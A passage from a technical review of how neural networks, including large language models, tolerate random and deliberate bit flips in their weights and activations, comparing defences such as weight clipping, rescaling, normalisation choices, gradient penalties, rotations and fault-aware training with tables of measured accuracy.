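The rescaling objection, that multiplying all the weights by a constant should make no difference, holds only if the quantisation range adapts to the weights. The 8-bit format in these experiments always covers −2 to 1.98. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the weights use only a quarter of that range, and flipping the highest bit moves a weight by 2, four times the largest weight. Scaling the largest weight to t = 1.97 multiplies the weights by c = 3.94, so the same flip moves a weight by only about 0.51 on the original scale. Per-layer quantisation, which adapts the range to each layer, would give almost the same error without any scaling.

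For floating-point weights, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assume that the highest exponent bit never flips. They suggest protecting it with error correction or keeping all weights between −2 and 2, where the bit is always zero. A chip could then read the bit as zero regardless of what is stored. Only two weights across four pretrained ImageNet classifiers fell outside this range.

If the highest exponent bit is fixed at zero, no combination of other flips can produce a number as large as 2. Floating point then behaves like a fixed-range format, and scaling a layer to fill that range stops a corrupted weight from growing much beyond the layer's largest uncorrupted weight. Scaled weights that reach 2 lose this protection because they need the highest exponent bit to be one. In the experiments, accuracy fell sharply beyond this point.

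*TrainSDC* (2026) uses a similar method to protect gradients while a language model trains. It multiplies the loss by a power of two, which raises the exponent of every gradient and changes zero bits in the exponent to ones. A flip in one of those bits then shrinks the gradient instead of enlarging it.

The table shows the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers for two values of t. The 32-bit results depend on the assumption about the highest exponent bit.

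| Network | Format | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | t = 1 | t just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32-bit floating point | 0.1% | 69.76% | 14.78% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit floating point | 0.1% | 76.15% | 4.83% | 53.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit fixed point | 0.01% | 66.87% | 32.59% | 63.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit fixed point | 0.01% | 72.26% | 14.38% | 68.80% |

The 54-point improvement that the abstract claims for the 8-bit ResNet-50 is the difference between the last two columns. But the weights at t = 1 have already been scaled to make the largest in each layer equal 1, so the comparison shows only the effect of doubling the stored weights. Without scaling, errors would be larger than at t = 1 in layers whose largest weight is below 1, and smaller in layers whose largest weight is above 1.

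Weight scaling needs no retraining, but the chip has to divide every weight it reads by a scaling constant. In a network with ReLU activations, it can instead divide the logits once by the product of all the constants. This reduced AlexNet's clean accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh attribute to lost precision at large magnitudes. The shortcut does not work with strongly curved activation functions such as tanh.

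Both remedies add work at run time, unlike a defence that acts only on training. Both papers test only random bit flips. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could still set selected weights to the limit of the saturating function or reverse their signs.

### Scale factors, inputs and activations

Even a fixed-point network usually stores some floating-point numbers, including the steps Δ that convert stored integers into weights. A flip in the highest exponent bit of Δ multiplies every weight that shares it. *From Arithmetic to Logic* therefore rates formats with a stored scale as less resilient than plain integers. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites an attack, Flip-S, that corrupts scale factors and gets past existing protection for critical bits.

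Clipping does not protect the data passing through the network either. In a low-voltage chip, the memory that holds the weights may also hold the input image and the activations. Stutz and colleagues stored inputs and activations in 8 bits and flipped bits at random in the input and in the activations after each block of layers. The table gives the error of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, in percent, with faults in one place at a time. The bound is the per-layer limit on the weights, and the last four networks were also trained with random bit errors.

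| Bound | Bit errors during training | Clean error | 1% errors in weights | 0.5% errors in inputs | 0.5% errors in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 4.96 | 7.04 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
| 0.1 | None | 5.62 | 6.65 | 26.50 | 27.36 |
| 0.25 | Weights | 4.62 | 6.36 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| 0.25 | Weights and inputs | 5.50 | 7.49 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| 0.25 | Activations | 5.43 | 7.96 | 21.90 | 10.16 |
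| 0.25 | Weights, inputs and activations | 9.16 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

Tightening the weight bound from 0.25 to 0.1 made the network slightly more tolerant of faults in its weights, but less tolerant of faults in its inputs and activations. Error without faults also rose, but that rise accounts for less than a fifth of the increase in error under either input or activation faults.

A plausible reason is that clipping does not make these faults smaller. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 whatever the weights are, and group normalisation restores the spread of the activations even when the weights shrink. If the tighter bound also narrows the margins, faults of the same size will change more answers. Stronger weight decay did help against flipped activations in the adversarially trained networks of Fasfous and colleagues, but those networks had unusually wide quantisation ranges.

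Training on the relevant faults helps much more than tightening the bound, but the protection does not transfer well to other faults. Training with errors in the weights barely affected tolerance to errors in the input. Adding input errors to that training reduced the error under input faults from 22.40% to 9.10%, but raised the error under activation faults from 19.83% to 25.83%. Training on all three kinds of fault gave reasonable protection against each, but nearly doubled the error without faults.

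Another defence, range restriction, truncates activations that exceed the values seen on normal data. It can stop a huge number from spreading, but Abumandour and colleagues found that it did nothing against their attack on the biases of 8-bit image classifiers, which already clip their activations to nearly the same limits.

### Transformers and large language models

Large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all positions in a text. *Global Clipper* (2024), which studies object detectors built on transformers, argues that attention lets a fault spread much further than in a convolutional network, where each unit takes input from only a small area of the image. Range restriction designed for convolutional networks worked less well on these detectors, so the paper also limits the outputs of the linear layers inside attention.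 This is one reason results from small image classifiers may not carry over to large language models.

In floating-point language models, the exponent bits are the main weakness, as they are in image classifiers. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports the effects of random bit flips in the weights and activations of two Llama models stored in bfloat16. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until the rate reached one in 100,000, while flips in the exponent bits could be catastrophic at one in a trillion. At that rate, even the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, would average less than one flip in its weights, so a single flip can be enough to cause a catastrophic failure. Making the weights smaller would not prevent such a failure.

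Integer formats remove these jumps, but Liu and Chen found that one flipped bit can still ruin a language model with 8-bit weights. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Flipping the highest bit of one weight raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to about 428,000.

The format limited how far these weights could move, but the damage was large because each weight multiplied an unusually large activation, which bounding the weights does not reduce. Language models often have a few channels whose activations are far larger than the rest. In the small model OPT-125M, one channel reached about 6 while most others stayed within 0.2 of zero, so the same weight error did roughly thirty times as much damage there. The channel in Qwen2.5-7B reached 141.

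Liu and Chen's defence therefore spreads out the activations. It multiplies the activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with reflections) and the weights W by its transpose:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The product is unchanged apart from rounding, but Q spreads a large activation across many channels. An isolated activation of 6, spread evenly over 512 channels, contributes about 0.27 to each. The method mixes the most active channels most thoroughly and needs no retraining.

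One study randomly flipped 0.03% of the bits in the models' 8-bit weights, about 15.7 million flips in Qwen2.5-7B, in each of 1,000 trials. The unprotected Qwen model's perplexity exceeded 100 in 3.4% of trials, while the protected version's never rose above 8.43. Unprotected Llama-2-7B failed in only 0.1% of trials, so both models usually survived this rate without protection. *SANAI* tested higher rates, starting at 1%, and reports that unprotected language models fell to chance accuracy at all of them.

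All eight unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips by the 2019 bit-flip attack. With the rotation, two small models lasted 79 and 99 flips, and the other six did not reach that threshold within the 100-flip limit. An earlier rotation, designed only to make models easier to quantise, did about as well on five of the eight models. These results may be optimistic because stronger attacks exist.

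A control experiment suggests that the rotation works through its effect on activations rather than by removing outlying weights, although it mixes the weights too. When Liu and Chen assigned channels to the same mixing pattern at random, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after 100 flips was about 181,000, compared with 5.31 when the most active channels received the most mixing. On an Nvidia H200, the rotation increased the time to process a prompt by 5.2–14.1% and the time to generate each token by 0.5–9.8%.

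The rotation covers only the weights of linear layers, not word embeddings, scale factors or normalisation weights. This is a serious gap because CoarseHammer attacks high-precision parameters, including normalisation weights. The official files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, for example, store normalisation weights in 32-bit floating point. The rotation cannot simply be extended to these weights, because each one scales a single channel and mixing the channels would change the result.

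Weight clipping has been used in language models, but to protect them from analogue noise rather than bit flips. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted Phi-3-mini and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to analogue chips, which compute with electrical currents and add a small amount of noise to every weight. After each training step, they clipped the weights in each channel to a multiple of the channel's standard deviation. This limits the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one, which should also matter for bit errors in fixed point. Combined with noise during training, clipping kept performance under analogue noise close to that of ordinary models with 4-bit weights. This result is not evidence of tolerance to bit flips, because a flip can change a single weight far more than analogue noise does.

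Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, tested a related penalty under bit flips, but only in small networks that predict numerical values. The penalty is the ratio of the largest absolute weight feeding a unit to the average absolute weight. It was meant to stop a repair step from mistaking large healthy weights for corrupted ones. The full method, which also includes training on simulated faults, roughly doubled the time a network could run before needing a clean copy of its weights, so that gain can't be credited to the penalty alone. The tests also assumed that scale factors were protected.

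Weight bounds may not work well in large models, despite their spare capacity. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) finds that some larger models begin to fail at lower error rates than several smaller ones. In three reasoning models, bit flips in the attention and feed-forward layers caused damage at lower error rates than flips in the word embeddings, so a single bound for the whole model might protect the wrong parts.

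## How much clean accuracy do the defences cost, and can the cost be lowered?

On CIFAR-10, a bound tight enough to give most of the protection lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and a light L2 penalty doesn't lower it at all. But the clipped networks also rely on group normalisation, which lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points even without clipping, depending on the architecture. Per-layer bounds and random bit error training reduce the accuracy lost to clipping itself. Some other training methods improve both clean accuracy and fault tolerance, but only against faults that are milder or more predictable than random bit errors.

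### Accuracy as the penalty grows

Duddu and colleagues trained classifiers with L2 and L1 penalties of different strengths. They don't name the dataset, but the accuracies match their FashionMNIST results.

| Penalty | λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 98.60% | 88.90% | 9.70 |
| L2 | 0.0001 | 97.84% | 89.89% | 7.95 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 93.88% | 88.86% | 5.02 |
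| L2 | 0.1 | 66.57% | 65.74% | 0.83 |
| L1 | 0 | 96.77% | 89.53% | 7.24 |
| L1 | 0.0001 | 90.26% | 86.70% | 3.56 |
| L1 | 0.001 | 85.07% | 84.20% | 0.87 |
| L1 | 0.01 | 70.49% | 70.37% | 0.12 |

A light L2 penalty may raise test accuracy, because it stops the network from fitting accidental details of the training images. The gain of one point at λ = 0.0001 could be luck, since the two networks with no penalty already differ by 0.63 points. The drop in accuracy at λ = 0.1 is far too large to be luck. The network gets a third of its training images wrong, so the penalty is preventing it from learning the task. Accuracy must start to fall somewhere between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, but Duddu and colleagues report no values in that range. The L1 penalty lowers accuracy by almost three points even at λ = 0.0001.

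These figures give the clean accuracy lost at each strength of L2 regularisation, but not the fault tolerance gained, because there are no matching fault tests. Duddu and colleagues propose using the gap between training and test accuracy as a substitute, because they expect a network that overfits less to tolerate more faults. This substitute works poorly, as it would rank the nearly useless network with λ = 0.1 as the most tolerant of the L2 networks. In their main comparison, the tuned L1 and L2 networks have similar gaps of 9.46 and 8.64 points, yet the L2 network was 20 points more accurate with 60% of the weights at zero.

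### Accuracy as the bound tightens

The data on weight clipping are better because Stutz and colleagues measured clean and robust error on the same networks. The table gives their error rates, in percent, for 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers with one bound for the whole network. The last column is the increase in error caused by the faults, calculated as the robust error at 1% bit errors minus the clean error.

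| w_max | Clean error | Robust error, 0.1% bit errors | Robust error, 1% bit errors | Added by 1% bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32 | 5.54 | 32.05 | 27.73 |
| 0.15 | 4.42 | 5.31 | 13.08 | 8.66 |
| 0.1 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 8.93 | 4.11 |
| 0.05 | 5.44 | 5.90 | 7.18 | 1.74 |
| 0.025 | 7.10 | 7.40 | 8.18 | 1.08 |

The loosest bound removes more than two-thirds of the damage from faults and adds 0.1 points of clean error, or nine of the 9,000 test images. Each further tightening adds more clean error and prevents less damage. Tightening the bound from 0.05 to 0.025 reduces the damage by 0.66 points but raises the clean error by 1.66, so the robust error also rises. The network with the tightest bound is the least sensitive to faults, but it is the wrong choice because it makes so many mistakes without them.

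Stutz and colleagues attribute the rise in clean error to lower confidence. The network's average confidence in its answers is 95.90% with a weight bound (w_max) of 0.05 but only 84.69% with a bound of 0.025. For the same features, a tighter bound reduces the largest gap the last layer can produce between logits. That layer receives 256 non-negative features, and each feature h_j can widen the gap between two logits by at most 2·w_max·h_j. If the nine wrong classes tie, a confidence of 96% needs a gap of about 5.4 between the right class and the others. The features must therefore add up to at least 54 with w_max = 0.05, and at least 108 with w_max = 0.025.

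The network can't easily make up for this with larger features, because group normalisation resets their spread and clipping restricts the learned scale applied afterwards. Stutz and colleagues write this scale as 1 plus a learned number and clip only the learned number, since a scale limited to 0.1 would shrink every activation. At w_max = 0.025, the scale stays between 0.975 and 1.025.

The loss of clean accuracy from a given bound is uncertain by about half a point. For their tests with chosen flips, Stutz and colleagues report a clean error of 4.89% for an unclipped network and 5.34% for one clipped at 0.05. That is an increase of 0.45 points, compared with 1.12 in the table. On MNIST, a bound of 0.05 raised clean error from 0.37% to 0.38%, and on TinyImageNet, a bound of 0.1 raised it from 36.77% to 37.42%. With four or fewer bits per weight, clipping lowers clean error because it brings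 the few available values closer together. For comparison, restricting a ResNet-20 to two-valued weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

### Choosing the bound

The best bound depends on how many faults the designer expects. At 0.1% bit errors, the loosest bound gives the lowest robust error, and a bound of 0.05 is worse than none. It also depends on how often the faults occur. If they are present for a fraction f of the time, the average error is

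(1 − f)·(clean error) + f·(robust error).

For 1% random bit errors, by this formula, it is best to have no bound if f is below about 0.5%, a bound of 0.15 up to about 9%, 0.1 up to about 26%, and 0.05 above that. A bound of 0.025 is never best. These thresholds are rough because some depend on small differences in clean error, but they show that the best bound can change with f even when the measurements are the same. A chip that always runs at low voltage has f close to 1 and should use 0.05. Stutz and colleagues estimate that running at low voltage with 8-bit weights saves about 20% of the energy and adds less than 0.8 percentage points of error.

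The formula counts every error equally, so it would recommend no bound if f were tiny, as it may be for a deliberate attack. An attacker will choose moments when a wrong answer does the most harm, so a designer worried about attacks should weight those errors more heavily and use robust errors measured with deliberately chosen flips. For any threat, the designer should compare bounds on a separate set of images, because choosing the bound on the final test images will make the reported error slightly too low.

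### The price of group normalisation

The figures above for accuracy lost to clipping all compare two networks that both use group normalisation. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which is usually more accurate. The table gives the clean error, in percent, of unclipped networks with each type of normalisation.

| Dataset | Architecture | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Cost of switching |
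|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 3.67 | 6.81 | 3.14 |
| TinyImageNet | SimpleNet | 35.91 | 41.24 | 5.33 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 32.72 | 36.39 | 3.67 |

Stutz and colleagues use SimpleNet for all their CIFAR-10 clipping results. Switching this network to group normalisation raises its clean error about as much as a weight bound of 0.1 does. For the ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, switching raises clean error more than five times as much as the same bound. Moving from an ordinary SimpleNet to a clipped one with group normalisation raises clean error from 3.83% to 4.82%, an increase of 0.99 percentage points, which is about twice the 0.50 points found in the clipping comparison.

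Batch normalisation's stored averages don't match the activations of a faulty network. Group normalisation avoids this mismatch by computing its averages from each image, which is the reason to accept some loss of clean accuracy. The table compares the two methods in SimpleNet on CIFAR-10, with values in percent.

| Normalisation | w_max | Clean error | 0.1% bit errors | 0.5% bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
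| Group | None | 4.32 | 5.54 | 11.28 |
| Group | 0.1 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 6.95 |
| Batch | None | 3.83 | 6.36 | 52.52 |
| Batch | 0.1 | 4.46 | 5.32 | 8.25 |

Clipping removes most of batch normalisation's disadvantage at these rates. With both networks clipped, batch normalisation is slightly better at 0.1% bit errors and slightly worse at 0.5%. The difference becomes large only at 1%, at 18.32% against 8.93%. A designer who expects few random errors can therefore keep batch normalisation and avoid the loss of clean accuracy from switching. This isn't safe against an attacker, because 160 chosen bit flips ruined a clipped network with batch normalisation.

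Batch normalisation can also compute fresh averages from the images it is classifying. With clipping, this reduces the robust error at 0.5% bit errors from 8.25% to 7.29%, but raises it at 0.1% from 5.32% to 6.57%. Faults do little damage at the lower rate, so most of that increase must come from the fresh averages. Extrapolating linearly from these two results to zero faults gives a clean error of about 6.4%. Stutz and colleagues list 4.46%, the same as with stored averages, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The method also needs several images at once, and each image's prediction then depends on the others.

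Normalisation has another weakness, which switching to group normalisation may not remove. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, used gradients to choose ten parameters at a time in different parts of trained networks, then changed them. The normalisation layers were the most sensitive part of both a ResNet-34 and a transformer. The transformer's type of normalisation stores no averages, so its weak point must be its learned scales and biases, which group normalisation also has. Clipping helps because, with w_max = 0.1 and fixed-point storage, even a flipped bit leaves the scale between about 0.9 and 1.1.

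### Per-layer bounds and random bit errors

The easiest improvement is to give each layer its own bound. Per-layer clipping with w_max = 0.2 gives a clean error of 4.71% and a robust error of 6.53% at 1% bit errors, compared with 5.44% and 7.18% for a single bound of 0.05. Both results use the same architecture, data and number format.

The first convolutional layer and the last layer usually have the largest weights, so a single tight bound restricts them most. Per-layer clipping allows weights of up to 0.2 in the layer with the largest weights, while limiting those in other layers to as little as 0.04. With a looser bound, the last layer can produce wide gaps between logits from smaller features. Per-layer clipping requires an additional training run without clipping to set the bounds.

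Random bit error training reduces the robust error further. The table gives results for 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers, in percent.

| Bound | Bit errors during training | Clean error | 1% bit errors | 1.5% bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all layers | None | 4.82 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| 0.1 for all layers | 1% | 4.90 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| 0.25 per layer | None | 4.96 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| 0.25 per layer | 0.1% | 4.49 | 6.65 | 7.59 |
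| 0.25 per layer | 1% | 4.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

The last network's clean error is only 0.3 points above the unclipped network's, and its robust error is lower than that of any network clipped without this training. The bit errors may not have improved clean accuracy, though. Loosening the per-layer bound from 0.2 to 0.25 should do no harm, yet it raised the clean error from 4.71% to 4.96%, so chance differences between training runs are probably about as large as the apparent gain from 4.96% to 4.62%. The improvement at 1.5% bit errors is easier to trust because it appears under both kinds of bound and is much larger with the single bound.

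Training with random bit errors computes two losses at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. It can also reduce clean accuracy a lot on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, training with 1% random bit errors raised the clean error of a clipped network from 37.42% to 42.30%. Adversarial bit error training raised it only to 37.83% and gave lower robust errors against 80 and 160 adversarially chosen bit flips.

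### Learning features before labels

Duddu and colleagues split training into two phases to avoid the trade-off between penalty strength and accuracy. In the first, the network's early layers learn without labels. They turn each image into a set of features, a second network rebuilds the image from those features, and both learn to make the copy closer to the original. At the same time, a third network learns to distinguish the features from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the early layers learn to make the two harder to tell apart, which spreads the features smoothly. In the second phase, the researchers add a classifier on top of the early layers and train the whole network with labels in the usual way.

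The table gives test accuracy without faults.

| Dataset and network | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Two-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 89.42% | 88.96% | 88.52% | 90.25% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 90.94% | 91.19% | 90.61% | 91.55% |
| CIFAR-10, seven convolutional layers | 86.11% | 77.78% | 87.21% | 87.58% |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 81.71% | 81.68% | 81.71% | 81.77% |

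Two-phase training has the highest accuracy in every row, although its lead in the last row is only a few images. It also did best under faults. With 60% of the weights at zero, its accuracy was 84.36%, compared with 81.66% for L2, but 1.73 points of that 2.70-point lead were already there without faults. The benefit is clearer for dead units. With 68% of them dead, two-phase training reached 84.60% and L2 reached 78.51%. With 40% of the filters faulty, two-phase training lost 12.58 points of accuracy and L2 lost 24.98.

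The comparison uses the same networks and faults but different amounts of training. On FashionMNIST, the first phase alone ran for 2,000 passes through the data. The L2 baseline may also be weak. In the first row it is less accurate than the network trained without a penalty, although a light L2 penalty reached 89.89% in the earlier experiment. If that was the same network, a better choice of λ would cut the lead in clean accuracy to 0.36 points.

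Duddu and colleagues also argue that the contest over the features limits the worst damage a fault can do. But their training never puts a fault into the network, so the contest limits only how far the intact network's features depart from a bell curve, and any fault tolerance is a side effect. Their tests cover only values stuck at zero, and flipped bits could give a different result.

### Penalising the gradient instead of the weights

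A penalty can also target the damage from a small fault directly. If a fault adds a vector a to the parameters and g is the gradient of the loss, the loss changes by approximately a·g. Among all changes of length ε, the worst points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Sun and colleagues therefore minimise

loss + λ‖g‖.

This method steers training towards parameters around which the loss is fairly flat, whatever the size of the weights. On some tasks, applying the worst small change to the parameters at each step and training on the intact and changed parameters together gave better accuracy. That version closely resembles adversarial bit error training, except that it changes many parameters slightly instead of flipping a few bits.

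Clean performance improved on all five tasks tested. The table gives four of them, with the results after a worst-case change of fixed length to the parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and lower perplexity is better.

| Task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, gradient method | After change, ordinary training | After change, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
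| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 94.26% | 96.12% | 71.44% | 87.92% |
| TinyImageNet (accuracy) | 66.56% | 67.06% | 41.79% | 52.51% |
| German to English (BLEU) | 35.33 | 35.69 | 11.17 | 31.25 |
| Language modelling (perplexity) | 70.09 | 68.28 | 452.03 | 70.61 |

Each row compares the same model on the same task, so the comparison is fair except for the extra computation. But Sun and colleagues found that increasing the size of the change used in training raises clean accuracy only up to a point, after which accuracy falls.

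These faults are very different from flipped bits. For the two image classifiers in the table, the change had length 0.2 and was spread over all of the roughly 21 million parameters of a ResNet-34. With 8-bit weights and q_max = 0.1, one flip of the highest bit moves a single weight by half that length, and 1% random bit errors would produce a change of length about 50. Random errors mostly don't point in the worst direction, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, but an approximation based on the gradient is unlikely to hold for changes that large.

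The rescaling objection also applies to the gradient penalty. In a layer followed by normalisation, doubling the weights halves the gradient without changing the network's outputs. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the weights larger, which also increases the error from each bit flip in fixed-point storage. Combining the penalty with weight clipping would prevent this, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Stutz and colleagues tried it.

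Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating on Gradient Regularization for Testing Neural Networks*, tested a gradient penalty against flipped bits. They flipped one random bit at a time in 32-bit floating-point weights, about 16,600 different bits per network, and ran 10,000 test images with each flip. A fault is "masked" if the output stays exactly the same, and "critical" if the predicted class changes. In the remaining cases, the scores change but the class does not. Each cell of the table gives the CIFAR-10 result for ordinary training, then the result for the gradient penalty.

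| Network | Clean accuracy | Masked | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.52%, 93.48% | 30.80%, 28.46% | 2.46%, 2.52% |
| ResNet-9 | 92.17%, 91.55% | 23.03%, 21.81% | 2.77%, 2.86% |
| LeNet | 79.36%, 78.04% | 91.28%, 82.22% | 0.34%, 0.76% |
| VGG-11 | 90.10%, 90.37% | 50.11%, 43.49% | 2.18%, 2.29% |
| VGG-16 | 91.61%, 91.62% | 41.32%, 35.91% | 2.29%, 2.36% |

With the penalty, more faults affected the network's output. The penalty did not reduce the rate of harmful faults, and in LeNet it doubled that rate. Hardware tests can find a broken memory cell more easily if it affects the output, so Bellarmino and colleagues suggest keeping a second set of weights just for such tests.

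This result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. The highest exponent bit is one bit in 32, or 3.1%. If flipping it reduces a ten-class network to guessing, about nine in ten of its answers will change, which gives a critical rate of 2.8%. The two ResNets and two VGG networks all come close to this figure with or without the penalty, so nearly all their critical faults are probably flips of that one bit. Flatness around the trained parameters doesn't help against so large a change. A fair test of the gradient penalty would use fixed-point weights, which rule out such jumps.

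The choice of optimiser had a larger effect than the penalty. When Bellarmino and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with Adam instead of AdaDelta, critical faults fell from 2.46% to 1.12%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 93.52% to 90.50%, so average accuracy with a fault present fell from 91.24% to 89.50%.

### Training around known faults

Some memory cells are permanently stuck at 0 or 1. If the manufacturer has tested a chip and knows which ones, training can take them into account. Biswas, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training*, do this with a penalty that pulls each weight towards the nearest value its own cells can still store:

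loss + λ·Σ_i (distance from w_i to the nearest value it can store)²,

with an additional scaling factor for each layer. Suppose a 4-bit weight stores whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0. The cells can then hold only 0 to 3 and 8 to 11. A weight that would ideally be 6 has to settle at 3 or 8, and the other weights learn to compensate. Every four passes through the data, the method also moves the affected weights to their nearest possible values.

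With 20% of all bits stuck, a 3-bit CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92% accuracy, one point below its fault-free, full-precision version. On ImageNet, a 4-bit ResNet-18 with 10% of its bits stuck reached 67.34%, a loss of 2.3 points. Without training that accounts for stuck bits, accuracy collapses before 10% of bits are stuck. A stuck bit does no harm when it already has the right value, so 20% stuck bits correspond to roughly 10% flipped bits. Clipped networks tolerate far fewer flipped bits, about 1%.

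Biswas and colleagues list their results next to those of five earlier methods, but the earlier results come from different networks, number formats and fault rates, and some are for handwritten digits. They also compare their method with a simpler one that only moves each weight to its nearest possible value during training. This comparison uses the same networks and fault rates, and the version with the penalty was more accurate in every case.

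Training a network for a chip's own faults requires a fault map and a round of retraining for every chip. Stutz and colleagues found that a network trained for one pattern of errors does badly on others. Their network clipped at 0.15, trained on a fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits flipped, had an error of 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate. Changing a chip's voltage can also increase the error, even if fewer bits fail, because the network can come to depend on the faults it was trained with. An unclipped network trained the same way had an error of 7.87% on its own pattern, but 14.14% when only 1% of the bits failed, all of which had also failed during training.

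A fault map may not be necessary at such rates. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with per-layer clipping and random bit errors, without using the fault pattern of the chip they later tested it on. Its error was 7.58% under that chip's measured faults, which affected about 2.75% of the bits. Retraining for each chip therefore makes most sense at much higher fault rates. It doesn't protect against an attacker's bit flips, because a fault map can't list them in advance.
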